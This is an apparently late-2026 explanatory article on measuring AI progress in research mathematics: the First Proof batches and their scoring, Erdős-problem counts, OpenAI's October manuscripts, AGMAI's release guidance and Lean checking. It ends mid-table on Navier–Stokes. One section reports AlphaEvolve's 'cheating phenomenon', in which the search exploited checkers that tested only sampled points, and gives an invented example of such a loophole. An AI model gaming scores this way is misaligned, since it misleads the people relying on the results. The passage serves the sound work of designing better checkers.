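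The website QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best Tier 4 score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43 in an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some early systems may have lost marks for correct answers. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best system at launch had answered all of those correctly, its score would have been only about 47%, so faulty marking can't account for most of the rise.

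A correct answer also doesn't require a proof. Suppose a problem asks how many regions a circle is divided into when straight lines join every pair of 100 points on it, with no three lines meeting at a point inside. A system could count the regions for small cases, guess a formula and substitute 100. Mathematicians distrust this method because the count is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 for six. A program that only compares numbers would still give a correct guess full marks. Lean would not accept a guess, but somebody first has to write the argument in a form that the software can read.

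### First Proof and its informal first batch

The mathematicians Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams run First Proof, a test in which AI systems write proofs and mathematicians read them. The contributors of the problems have solved them but not published the solutions, so a system can't find a solution online or reproduce one from its training data.

*First Proof* (2026) presented the first ten questions in February, with the answers encrypted. Anyone could work on them for a week. The organisers did not grade the results or check whether people had helped the AI systems. They later described this batch as an experiment that helped them design the next one.

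The lack of rules made the results hard to interpret. OpenAI set up an exchange between its model and ChatGPT to verify and polish some proofs, and for some problems people selected the best of a few attempts to present. This selection is best-of-n sampling with a human judge in place of a reward model. If a system has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and an expert can recognise a correct proof, then three independent attempts raise the success rate from 33% to 70%. OpenAI acknowledged that its process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be.

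According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the entrants together solved at least six of the ten problems, and some of the answers were nearly impossible to check. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues later published their own solutions, with comments on the best AI responses, in *First Proof Solutions and Comments*.

### How the second batch worked

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran all the tests themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

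1. Mathematicians submitted problems that called for a nonstandard idea and had a proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, each contributor described what was new in the proof and how hard it had been to find. Another expert checked the human proof.
2. The contributors tried their problems on several leading models, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two problems because a short route from the existing literature turned up. None of the models solved any of the ten problems that remained.
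3. Each competing system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to produce its proofs, without any human help.
4. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, and two or three referees with expertise in the field read each proof.

Four systems took part. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. Academic teams built the other three, which are harnesses that call publicly available models many times and check or combine the results.

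Referees placed each proof in one of four categories: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. When referees hesitated between minor and major revisions, the organisers asked whether they were confident enough in a specialist's ability to repair the gap that they didn't need to see the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof had to pass, however poor its writing or citations.

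The standard is similar to the one journals use, but it left some cases unclear. Scientific American reported that the best system had solved "six or seven" problems, because some of its answers were borderline. The referee has to judge how easily someone else could repair the proof, so the verdict depends on the referee as well as on the proof.

### Seven out of ten, and what a pass showed

For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a passing solution. A group can do much better than its members. If four systems each had an independent 40% chance of solving a problem, at least one of them would solve it 87% of the time. In this batch, the best system came close to the group's total. First Proof's later figures imply that ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved seven problems by itself, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five. The group's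 total is useful for judging what AI can do when every available tool is used, but it overstates what a mathematician who subscribes to one of them will get.

Some passes were more impressive than others. Richard Schwartz, of Brown University, contributed a version of the question of how short a strip of paper can be and still be twisted into a Möbius band. The original had been open for almost 50 years when Schwartz solved it, after working on it on and off for about four years. He changed the setting so that a system couldn't simply apply his published theorem. Before the test, he predicted that a good graduate student who knew his solution could adapt it fairly quickly, and said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own.

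Three systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof into the new setting. Several solutions reused his wording and even the labels in his argument without citing his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues observe that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism. Because the solution to the problem was unpublished, the systems couldn't copy it, but they could still copy the idea behind it from Schwartz's paper. Recognising that an old proof will work in a new setting is a real mathematical skill, but a different one from the skill Schwartz needed to find the proof.

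For a problem about random processes, the three contributors had taken four to five weeks to prove that a certain equation has at most one long-run equilibrium. One system found a correct proof by a new route, and its proof impressed the referees. But no system made substantial progress on a geometry problem from Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who estimated that he had solved it in about two weeks, using a third of his working time. The time people need to solve a problem is therefore an unreliable guide to whether AI can solve it.

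The referees also noticed that AI proofs often covered routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest ones. In some, a crucial step rested on unspecified "standard arguments" or on cited papers that did not contain the result. Such proofs take a long time to assess because only a specialist can judge the part with the gap. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

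### The third batch makes wrong proofs costly

When only correct answers count, a system loses no points for a wrong proof, so it has no reason to leave a question blank. But a referee may spend a day checking that proof. First Proof (2026) therefore introduced negative scores in October to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

Referees now scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). An average of 0.5 or more counted as correct, and a missing answer scored 0. This changes the incentive to submit. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from submitting, so it gains by submitting only if p is above one half. If a wrong proof scored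 −0.5 instead, the break-even point would fall to one third.

Two systems might each be certain to solve five of the ten problems and have a 20% chance of solving each of the others. If one submits ten proofs and the other submits only the five that are certain to be correct, the first averages six correct answers and the second gets five, so counting correct answers favours guessing. On the new scale, the first averages 6 − 4 = 2 points and the second gets 5.

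Five systems took part, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models each one used. The last column of the table applies the same simplified scoring to the actual results, with 1 for each problem solved and −1 for each wrong submission. The referees' scores could fall anywhere in between.

| System | Models used | Proofs submitted | Problems solved | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
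| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra with other OpenAI, Claude and Gemini models | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Siege was the only system that declined to answer any problems, and it declined half of them. Three of its five proofs were right, compared with four of MerLean's ten, so a mathematician who had to check every submission might well prefer Siege. But First Proof's announcement led with the number of problems solved, as did most of its comparisons with June, so a developer who wants a high count still has a reason to submit every guess. The new scale will change behaviour only if developers and readers care about the points.

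ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra alone missed, but failed on one about geodesic boundaries, for which Astra scored 0.67. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. MerLean also used Astra but did worse than Astra alone, so a harness doesn't necessarily improve on its underlying model. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36, so ProofCouncil solved two more problems for about 52 times the money. First Proof raises the concern that access to computing power may become a barrier to basic research.

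This complicates First Proof's conclusion about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Humanize ran on one such model, Kimi K3, and every proof it submitted contained major errors. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. First Proof infers that open models lag further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch measured on general tests. That may be true, but the evidence comes from one model in one harness, and it can't show how much each contributed to the failure. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

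### Why the batches don't add up

ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. Because the organisers changed the test each time, these results do not establish a trend, and combining ProofCouncil's scores into 16 problems out of 20 would be misleading.

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
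| Who ran the systems | The entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Marking | Informal discussion | One of four grades | Scores from −1 to 1 |
| Wrong answer compared with no answer | No formal penalty | No penalty | Lower score |

Contributors to the second batch tested their problems on the leading models of the time, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. If the organisers screen each new batch against better models, the problems may become harder as the systems improve, and a constant score would then represent progress. Screening also keeps some of the easiest problems for AI out of the test, so the score does not measure the share of all research problems that AI can solve.

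Ten problems is also a very small sample. A system with a steady 80% chance of solving each problem would, by luck, solve at least two more in one batch than in the previous one about one time in five. The organisers can't remove this uncertainty by giving old problems to new systems, because the solutions are public and may have entered the training data. Better performance at lower cost suggests real progress between June and October, but the two scores can't measure how much.

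### Which mathematicians did AI compete with?

After the second batch, Nature reported that the AI models "didn't live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians". It also described the test as the first to combine research-level problems, answers absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. That description is fair, but the comparison with top mathematicians is less straightforward.

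Each problem was included because its contributors had already solved it, so as a group they score ten out of ten. None of them had to solve the other nine problems. Specialists in stochastic equations might need months to learn enough geometry to attempt Guth's problem. The contributors also didn't have to finish in 24 hours. Two of them had spent four or five months in total on a problem about lattices, while a referee thought an expert with the right background could solve another problem in a few hours.

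AI systems could therefore outperform any single mathematician across the ten fields and still do worse than the relevant specialist in each. Whether this makes them better mathematicians depends on how much one values breadth. A more direct comparison would be to give mathematicians the same ten problems and deadline, though few would want to spend a day on problems outside their field that they probably couldn't solve.

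In the third batch, referees also gave separate scores for exposition and attribution (whether a proof credits the work it relies on). They found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, and gave a third of ProofCouncil's responses a negative average for exposition. These flaws may not matter to a reader who only wants to know whether a statement is true, but they make a proof less useful to a mathematician who wants to learn the method or find out whose idea it was. Ranking the systems on all three scores together requires deciding how much exposition and attribution should count relative to correctness.

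### Letting a model do the marking

First Proof needed about 30 referees to mark 39 proofs in the second batch. Jiang and colleagues built a harness called Ansatz and had a language model, instead of referees, check its arguments on the problems from both batches, with web access turned off.

On the second batch, Ansatz recorded ten passes out of ten, three more than all the official entrants together. One of these was only a partial solution, which the researchers' own criterion allowed. For the other nine, the verifier model accepted a complete proof, but Jiang and colleagues say that this is not the same as expert approval.

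They also tested how much the choice of verifier matters. In one version of the system, the programs that proposed mathematical claims reviewed their own work, and they rejected 3 of 831 submissions. A fresh verifier then checked 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20, or about 10%. As a result, one problem that had counted as solved no longer did. The sample was not random, so 10% is not an error rate for the whole collection.

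On the third batch, Ansatz reported solutions to nine of the ten problems, the same nine that ProofCouncil had solved. This is mildly encouraging, because human referees had found those nine within reach of AI. However, one solution came only after the researchers lifted a time limit, and no expert has graded any of Ansatz's solutions, whereas ProofCouncil's had to satisfy human referees.

### Choosing what to prove

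All these tests give the system a question, whereas AM chose its own. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding interesting conjectures, and the right definitions and frameworks for approaching them, at least as important as proving them, but they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure this ability.

For the second batch, Sucharit Sarkar, of the University of California, Los Angeles, defined a new geometric object built from ways of pairing up the letters in a word, and asked whether one could shrink it continuously to a point. Before the test, he wrote that the novelty was in the definition, and that the object's properties were fairly easy to work out once one understood it. The test had to print the definition, so the systems started with the part he regarded as new. They still had to understand the definition, which was the difficulty he had in mind, but a correct proof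 could not show that they would have thought of it.

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers autonomously at the level of the best few published in 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt judges the quality of the papers. He offered three-to-one odds, so the bet made sense for him only if he thought the chance of such papers was below 25%. In February 2026 he wrote in an essay, *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, that he now expected to lose.

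Without the cost condition, Besiroglu could win with a paper that took a billion dollars of computing. ProofCouncil produced nine short proofs for $1,888, which suggests that cost may not be the main obstacle. But its problems came from mathematicians who already thought them worth solving and knew that each had a proof of at most 12 pages. An AI author would have to choose its own subject, and Litt would have to decide whether the choice was good.

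## Counting the open problems that AI has solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, lists on a website. Bloom pointed out that GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. He listed a problem as open if he himself knew of no solution, and he had missed these papers. Weil deleted the post. Finding the papers was useful, since old papers can be very hard to find, but GPT-5 had not solved any open problems.

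A problem that nobody has solved makes an attractive test because there is no answer to memorise and the difficulty isn't limited to what the examiner can solve. First Proof's contributors had to solve each problem before they could use it, whereas someone who settles a conjecture that specialists have attacked for forty years has outdone those specialists in at least one respect. Solutions are also easy to count, so the number of open problems solved has become a popular proxy for how good AI is at mathematics.

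A problem may have stayed open for forty years because it is hard or because nobody tried it. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, say that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. They make an exception for three famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. But even in that disproof, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood recognised ideas very similar to those in earlier papers that the AI had not credited.

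A list of solutions also leaves out the failures. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten more problems and said that each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it tried a thousand problems in all, the cost per solution, including the failed attempts, could be as much as $200,000.

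### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, the same one that produced the company's Navier–Stokes result in September. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts cover 372 problems and that the model had attempted about 4,000. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27%. It supplied a complete Lean proof for 42%.

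| What counts as a success | Number of problems | Share of the 372 published | Share of the 4,000 attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean proof of the result | about 156 | 42% | 3.9% |

The success rate is therefore 9.3% or 5.9%, depending on whether partial solutions count. A cautious reader might count only full solutions that also have a Lean proof. The published percentages only narrow the number of these to between about 19 and 156, or 0.5% to 3.9% of the problems attempted.

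Any of these rates would be astonishing for a human mathematician, and Leech and colleagues call the result "insanely impressive". They also note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The rate may have fallen because the longer list contains harder problems, rather than because the model got worse. Adding 4,000 hopeless problems to the list would have halved the success rate without any change in the model.

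The computing used per result also depends on whether failed attempts are counted. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the whole project used the equivalent of 12,000 hours, which is 32 hours per published result and 51 per full solution. The real figures may be higher, since a model can stop when it finds a proof but may run for much longer when it doesn't.

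By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. By that date nobody had confirmed that the statements in the Lean files matched the original problems.

The results also depend on each other. One manuscript claims to settle whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed. If those two results and the rest of the argument each have a 90% chance of being correct, the whole proof has about a 73% chance.

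Perhaps the most striking manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part ½. Earlier mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver near real part 1. The proof by OpenAI's model would rule out all zeros with real part above ⅞, and it has a Lean version with a short statement that is easy to inspect. The number theorist Frank Calegari remarked that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

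This result does not settle the Riemann hypothesis, but it fully solves the weaker "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which is the title OpenAI gave the paper. In a count of 372, it counts the same as a result that interests a dozen people. OpenAI said that it did not come from the standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

### Choosing the problems first

Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom describe announced AI solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". For their own test, they fix the set of problems before anyone runs a model. From the 652 problems still open on his site, Bloom chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting, provided that a person who solved one could publish the solution in a high-level journal. This gave 68 conjectures, each stated in Lean.

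A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with no human help or internet access. It can spend up to $300 and 72 hours. A checker accepts only a proof or disproof of the exact statement that Adamczewski and Bloom supplied, so the model can't get credit for proving something easier. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

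Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but the result did not count because it went over budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices at the time of the test, so its costs were calculated at another model's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At the correct prices, the disproof cost $405.

This third conjecture is the first problem on Bloom's list, and Erdős had posed it by 1931, when he was 18. It asks for n positive whole numbers such that no two different subsets have the same sum, with the largest number as small as possible. The powers of two work, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8 for n = 4, but the set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works and has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction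 of 2ⁿ. A historian of mathematics would probably rank this result above the two solutions that did count.

The researchers then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved five of the conjectures at least once. This cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture, compared with roughly $10,000 under the original rules. Astra solved two of the five in only one of three attempts, so luck also matters. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 of the other 63 conjectures, with two to five attempts at each. An announcement that "AI solves five famous Erdős problems" would have been true but would have left out these failures.

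A fixed list has its own oddities. One famous problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour a plane so that points exactly one unit apart have different colours. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, if there is a definite answer, and the test includes a separate conjecture for each number. A proof that the answer is 5 would settle all three and raise a model's score by 4.4 percentage points, more than Astra's entire score. The test probably also underrates some models, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Another mathematician would have chosen a different 68 problems; seven of Bloom's concern Sidon sets, a favourite subject of his.

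### Choosing the problems at random

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, avoided this by sampling at random. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, used language models to remove those that were not really open, then randomly selected 200 papers and took one conjecture from each. OpenAI's models made up to three attempts at each conjecture, with a stronger model each time, until it was resolved.

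| Attempt | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| Second (GPT-5.6 Sol Pro) | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| Third (GPT-6 Astra Pro) | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |

The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures (62.5%). A fresh copy of the same model checked each answer, and about 105 (84%) passed. The median cost of an attempt was between 41 cents and $1.71.

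These figures look far better than Astra's 3%, but Jenne and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of newly solved problems. No expert checked the answers, and a model reviewing work like its own may make the same mistakes. The value of the correct answers is also in doubt. The reviewing model judged about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two attempts to be standard examples that any specialist would try, such as a graph with a single point. Many of these exploited a missing condition that whoever posed the conjecture had presumably taken for granted. Some of the proofs followed quickly from known results, and nine settled conjectures that later preprints had already resolved.

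Mathematicians often end a paper with a conjecture because they expect somebody to make progress on it, and they may not have tried very hard themselves. Most of Bloom's problems have had decades of attention. Astra took part in both studies, so the difference between 62.5% and 3% reflects the choice of problems, the budgets and the standard of checking much more than any difference between the models. Random sampling shows how AI performs on the conjectures that mathematicians typically publish, unlike a company's announcement or a list of famous problems.

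It also shows that even with a fixed denominator, somebody has to decide whether a graph with one point refutes a conjecture. The person who made the conjecture would probably say that it doesn't.

### The claims of October and November

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, in mathematics, computer science and physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says that outside experts will organise the work of understanding them. The computer science result contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how slow any algorithm must be for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple conditions can all hold at once. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis,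 and the people who proposed it are in the group examining the claim. A separate group of physicists is handling the physics result and will decide whether to publish the AI's text, so outsiders couldn't yet check it.

Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that Anthropic also announced a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. It also describes a claim from the same period that the classes VP and VNP differ. VP contains families of polynomials that take a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications to compute. VNP includes all of VP, and nobody had been able to prove that it contains anything else. The question is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Eurasia Review still treats the new algorithms and the VP–VNP result as claims, and stresses that none of them would answer P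 versus NP.

The matrix multiplication result, which OpenAI posted on 24 November, has been checked more. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. Researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37 and wondered how much lower it could go. The claimed result from OpenAI's model is that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25.

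Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) rebuilt the Lean proof from OpenAI's files and ran it through two separate checking programs, and both accepted it. This makes an error in the logic unlikely, though OpenAI's own files still listed the formalisation as unchecked. As of early December, neither the 111-page paper nor the audit had been peer reviewed.

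### A result that nobody asked for

Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), which relays a New Scientist report of 4 December, describes how Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed a second result in the matrix paper. To prove the matrix theorem, the model had used a new limit on Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates like those in a computer chip.

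The limit concerns the very simple task of checking whether a list contains any duplicates. For tasks of this kind, researchers had proved only that the number of gates must grow in proportion to the length of the input. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives the new bound as n(log n)ᵃ gates for an input of length n, where a is some positive constant. The gain may be small. If a were 0.1, the bound for an input of a million would be only about 35% above n. But Williams called the problem "essentially a black hole", and researchers had been trying to prove any faster-than-proportional growth since the early 1970s.

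Zamir thinks this result may matter more than the one on matrix multiplication, and more than everything OpenAI's models had solved before. The result was not part of the task, and OpenAI had not announced it. Zamir said he didn't know whether anybody at the company had reviewed the paper before publishing it. A count of solved problems would have included the matrix exponent but left out the circuit bound, because people usually count from a list of questions they have already asked.

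The evidence for the bound is weaker than the evidence for the matrix theorem. OpenAI's Lean proof did not cover Boolean circuits in general. Zamir is confident that the missing step is correct and needs little extra mathematics. Go Check Yourself contains a Lean proof of the link to circuits, but its bound is conditional on a statement from OpenAI's work. As of early December, no mathematicians had formally reviewed the result.

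Some progress has no natural unit. After the mathematician Julia Stadlmann announced a result about gaps between prime numbers, AI companies improved on it within days. Results in this area are often bounds that others can tighten repeatedly. Someone counting solved problems might count every improvement as a success, or count none because no conjecture had been resolved. Neither count would be a good measure of Stadlmann's share of the credit. She found out that progress was possible, which is harder than improving on a result that has just appeared.

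The method of a proof can also be worth more than the answer. In spring 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt and got a solution to a 60-year-old Erdős problem about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. According to a news article reposted on SoylentNews, everyone who had worked on it began with the same few steps, while the model used a formula well known in a neighbouring area. Tao said the problem was "maybe easier than expected", so it would count for less if problems were weighted by difficulty. But he and Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University shortened the poorly written proof and already saw other uses for its central idea.

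### How mathematicians want companies to release results

On 21 September OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent group, AGMAI, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Wood. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) reports that the members are unpaid and that their first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing these results.

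AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week before the October release, recommends that a result somebody fully understands go through the usual preprint, peer review and talks. It sets out extra duties for companies whose results nobody understands yet, and OpenAI fulfilled some of them.

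| Recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Said that it was important to continue |
| Put the papers in a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Did so for ten results |
| Provide formal proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete ones for 42% and promised more |
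| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Published statistics on the problems attempted |
| Pay for work on understanding the results, with independent bodies choosing what to fund | Promised workshops and conferences, and later gave $5 million to the Simons Foundation |

The fifth recommendation matters most for anyone who wants a success rate. OpenAI's August announcement gave no figures for working one out, but in October readers could compare 372 with 4,000. They still have to rely on the company's choice of problems, and "comparable" is hard to define when nobody knows how difficult an unsolved problem is.

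The two sides disagree on the first recommendation. HuffPost Greece's *OpenAΙ* notes that the company agreed to work with the mathematicians but did not say it would stop the tests. OpenAI argues that it needs them to develop tools for scientists. AGMAI objects to the use of models that the wider scientific community can't access, and warns companies not to treat mathematical results as marketing.

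The group wants the companies to take responsibility for human understanding without directing it. OpenAI asked outside experts to organise the work for its October results in computer science and physics. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?* reports that the experts do not have to sign confidentiality agreements and that OpenAI will not claim academic credit for its models' discoveries. The experts do have to identify the earlier work that the results draw on.

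Another group, the Association for Human Mathematics, condemned the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compares this to the English mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects no direct practical use from any of the results. But he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all of the results could use those ideas to do new things, some of them practical.

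That work takes time and doesn't change the count. Lean had already confirmed that Astra's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about subset sums was correct, but Bloom still worked through it. He found that he could describe it more naturally in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), and posted a sketch on his website for others to use.

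## Machine-checked mathematics and the Navier–Stokes proof

A *checker* is a program that accepts or rejects an output by fixed rules. Lean is one example, and so were the tests that an evolved program passed by returning an empty list. A checker always gives the same verdict on the same output, however confidently the output is written, but that verdict depends on the rules somebody wrote.

### Loopholes in numerical scoring

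AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects. A language model writes and rewrites programs, and each program has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best object it can. A checker gives the object a numerical score, and the better programs become the starting point for the next round. In a simple case, a program proposes centres for a set of equal circles, and the score is the largest radius that the centres allow.

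In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. In some cases, the code tested a condition only at selected points, although the problem required it everywhere. In others, the set-up relied on answers from a cheap language model.

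As an invented example of the first kind of flaw, suppose the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the lowest possible average. The correct answer has an average of 0. The scoring code checks for negative values only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(100πx) is zero at all 101 points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes with an average of −0.5. Multiplying it by a thousand improves the score to −500.

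A programmer can close this gap by limiting the slope. If the slope never exceeds L and the test points are h apart, the function can't drop by more than Lh/2 between a test point and the nearest midpoint. With L = 10 and h = 0.01, a function whose tested values are all at least 0.05 can't be negative anywhere. The rule also rejects nonnegative functions that touch zero.

An average of −500 is impossible, so anyone would notice it. In research, the best possible score is usually unknown, so a false record may look just like a real one. Georgiev and colleagues therefore stress the choice of checker. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later AlphaEvolve study, says the mathematician's first job is to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

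Even an accurate score covers only the cases the code tests. For one problem, about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a construction that seemed to work in general. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean.

### What Lean checks

This is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem sum_even (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
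    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines state that if a is twice m and b is twice n, then a + b is twice m + n. In other words, the sum of two even numbers is even. The last line is the proof, which substitutes for a and b and multiplies out the bracket. Lean checks that each step follows from its rules and from theorems it has already accepted. Its keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a gap to fill later, so anyone relying on a Lean proof should confirm that it contains no such gaps and no extra assumptions.

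Lean can't check whether the statement is the one the author had in mind. If somebody typed 4 in place of every 2, Lean would still accept the file, but the theorem would be about multiples of four. A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but doesn't have to read the proof to know that the statement is true, which saves a lot of reading when the proof is a million lines long.

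Erdős problem 124 shows why someone needs to read the formal statement. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved the conjecture in Lean without help. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread started by Nguyễn (2025) on the Lean community's forum, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems first needed to confirm the formal statement.

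Erdős posed the problem in three papers, but in two of them he left out an important condition. Without it, the conjecture follows from Brown's criterion, a known result. Aristotle found and formalised a proof of this easier version within hours. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Harmonic's mathematician Boris Alexeev believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the conjecture as it appeared on the Erdős problems website. He may well have been right, since a Lean statement can be faithful to a text that omits a condition its author intended. Tao pointed out that nobody had noticed the omission until Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem.

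### What OpenAI claimed about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. Engineers and forecasters use them to design aircraft and predict the weather, but mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The speed might instead grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call *blow-up*. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for an answer.

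In the official description of the problem, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, Fefferman (2022) asks for a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Space | Outside force on the fluid | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth start leads to a smooth flow forever |
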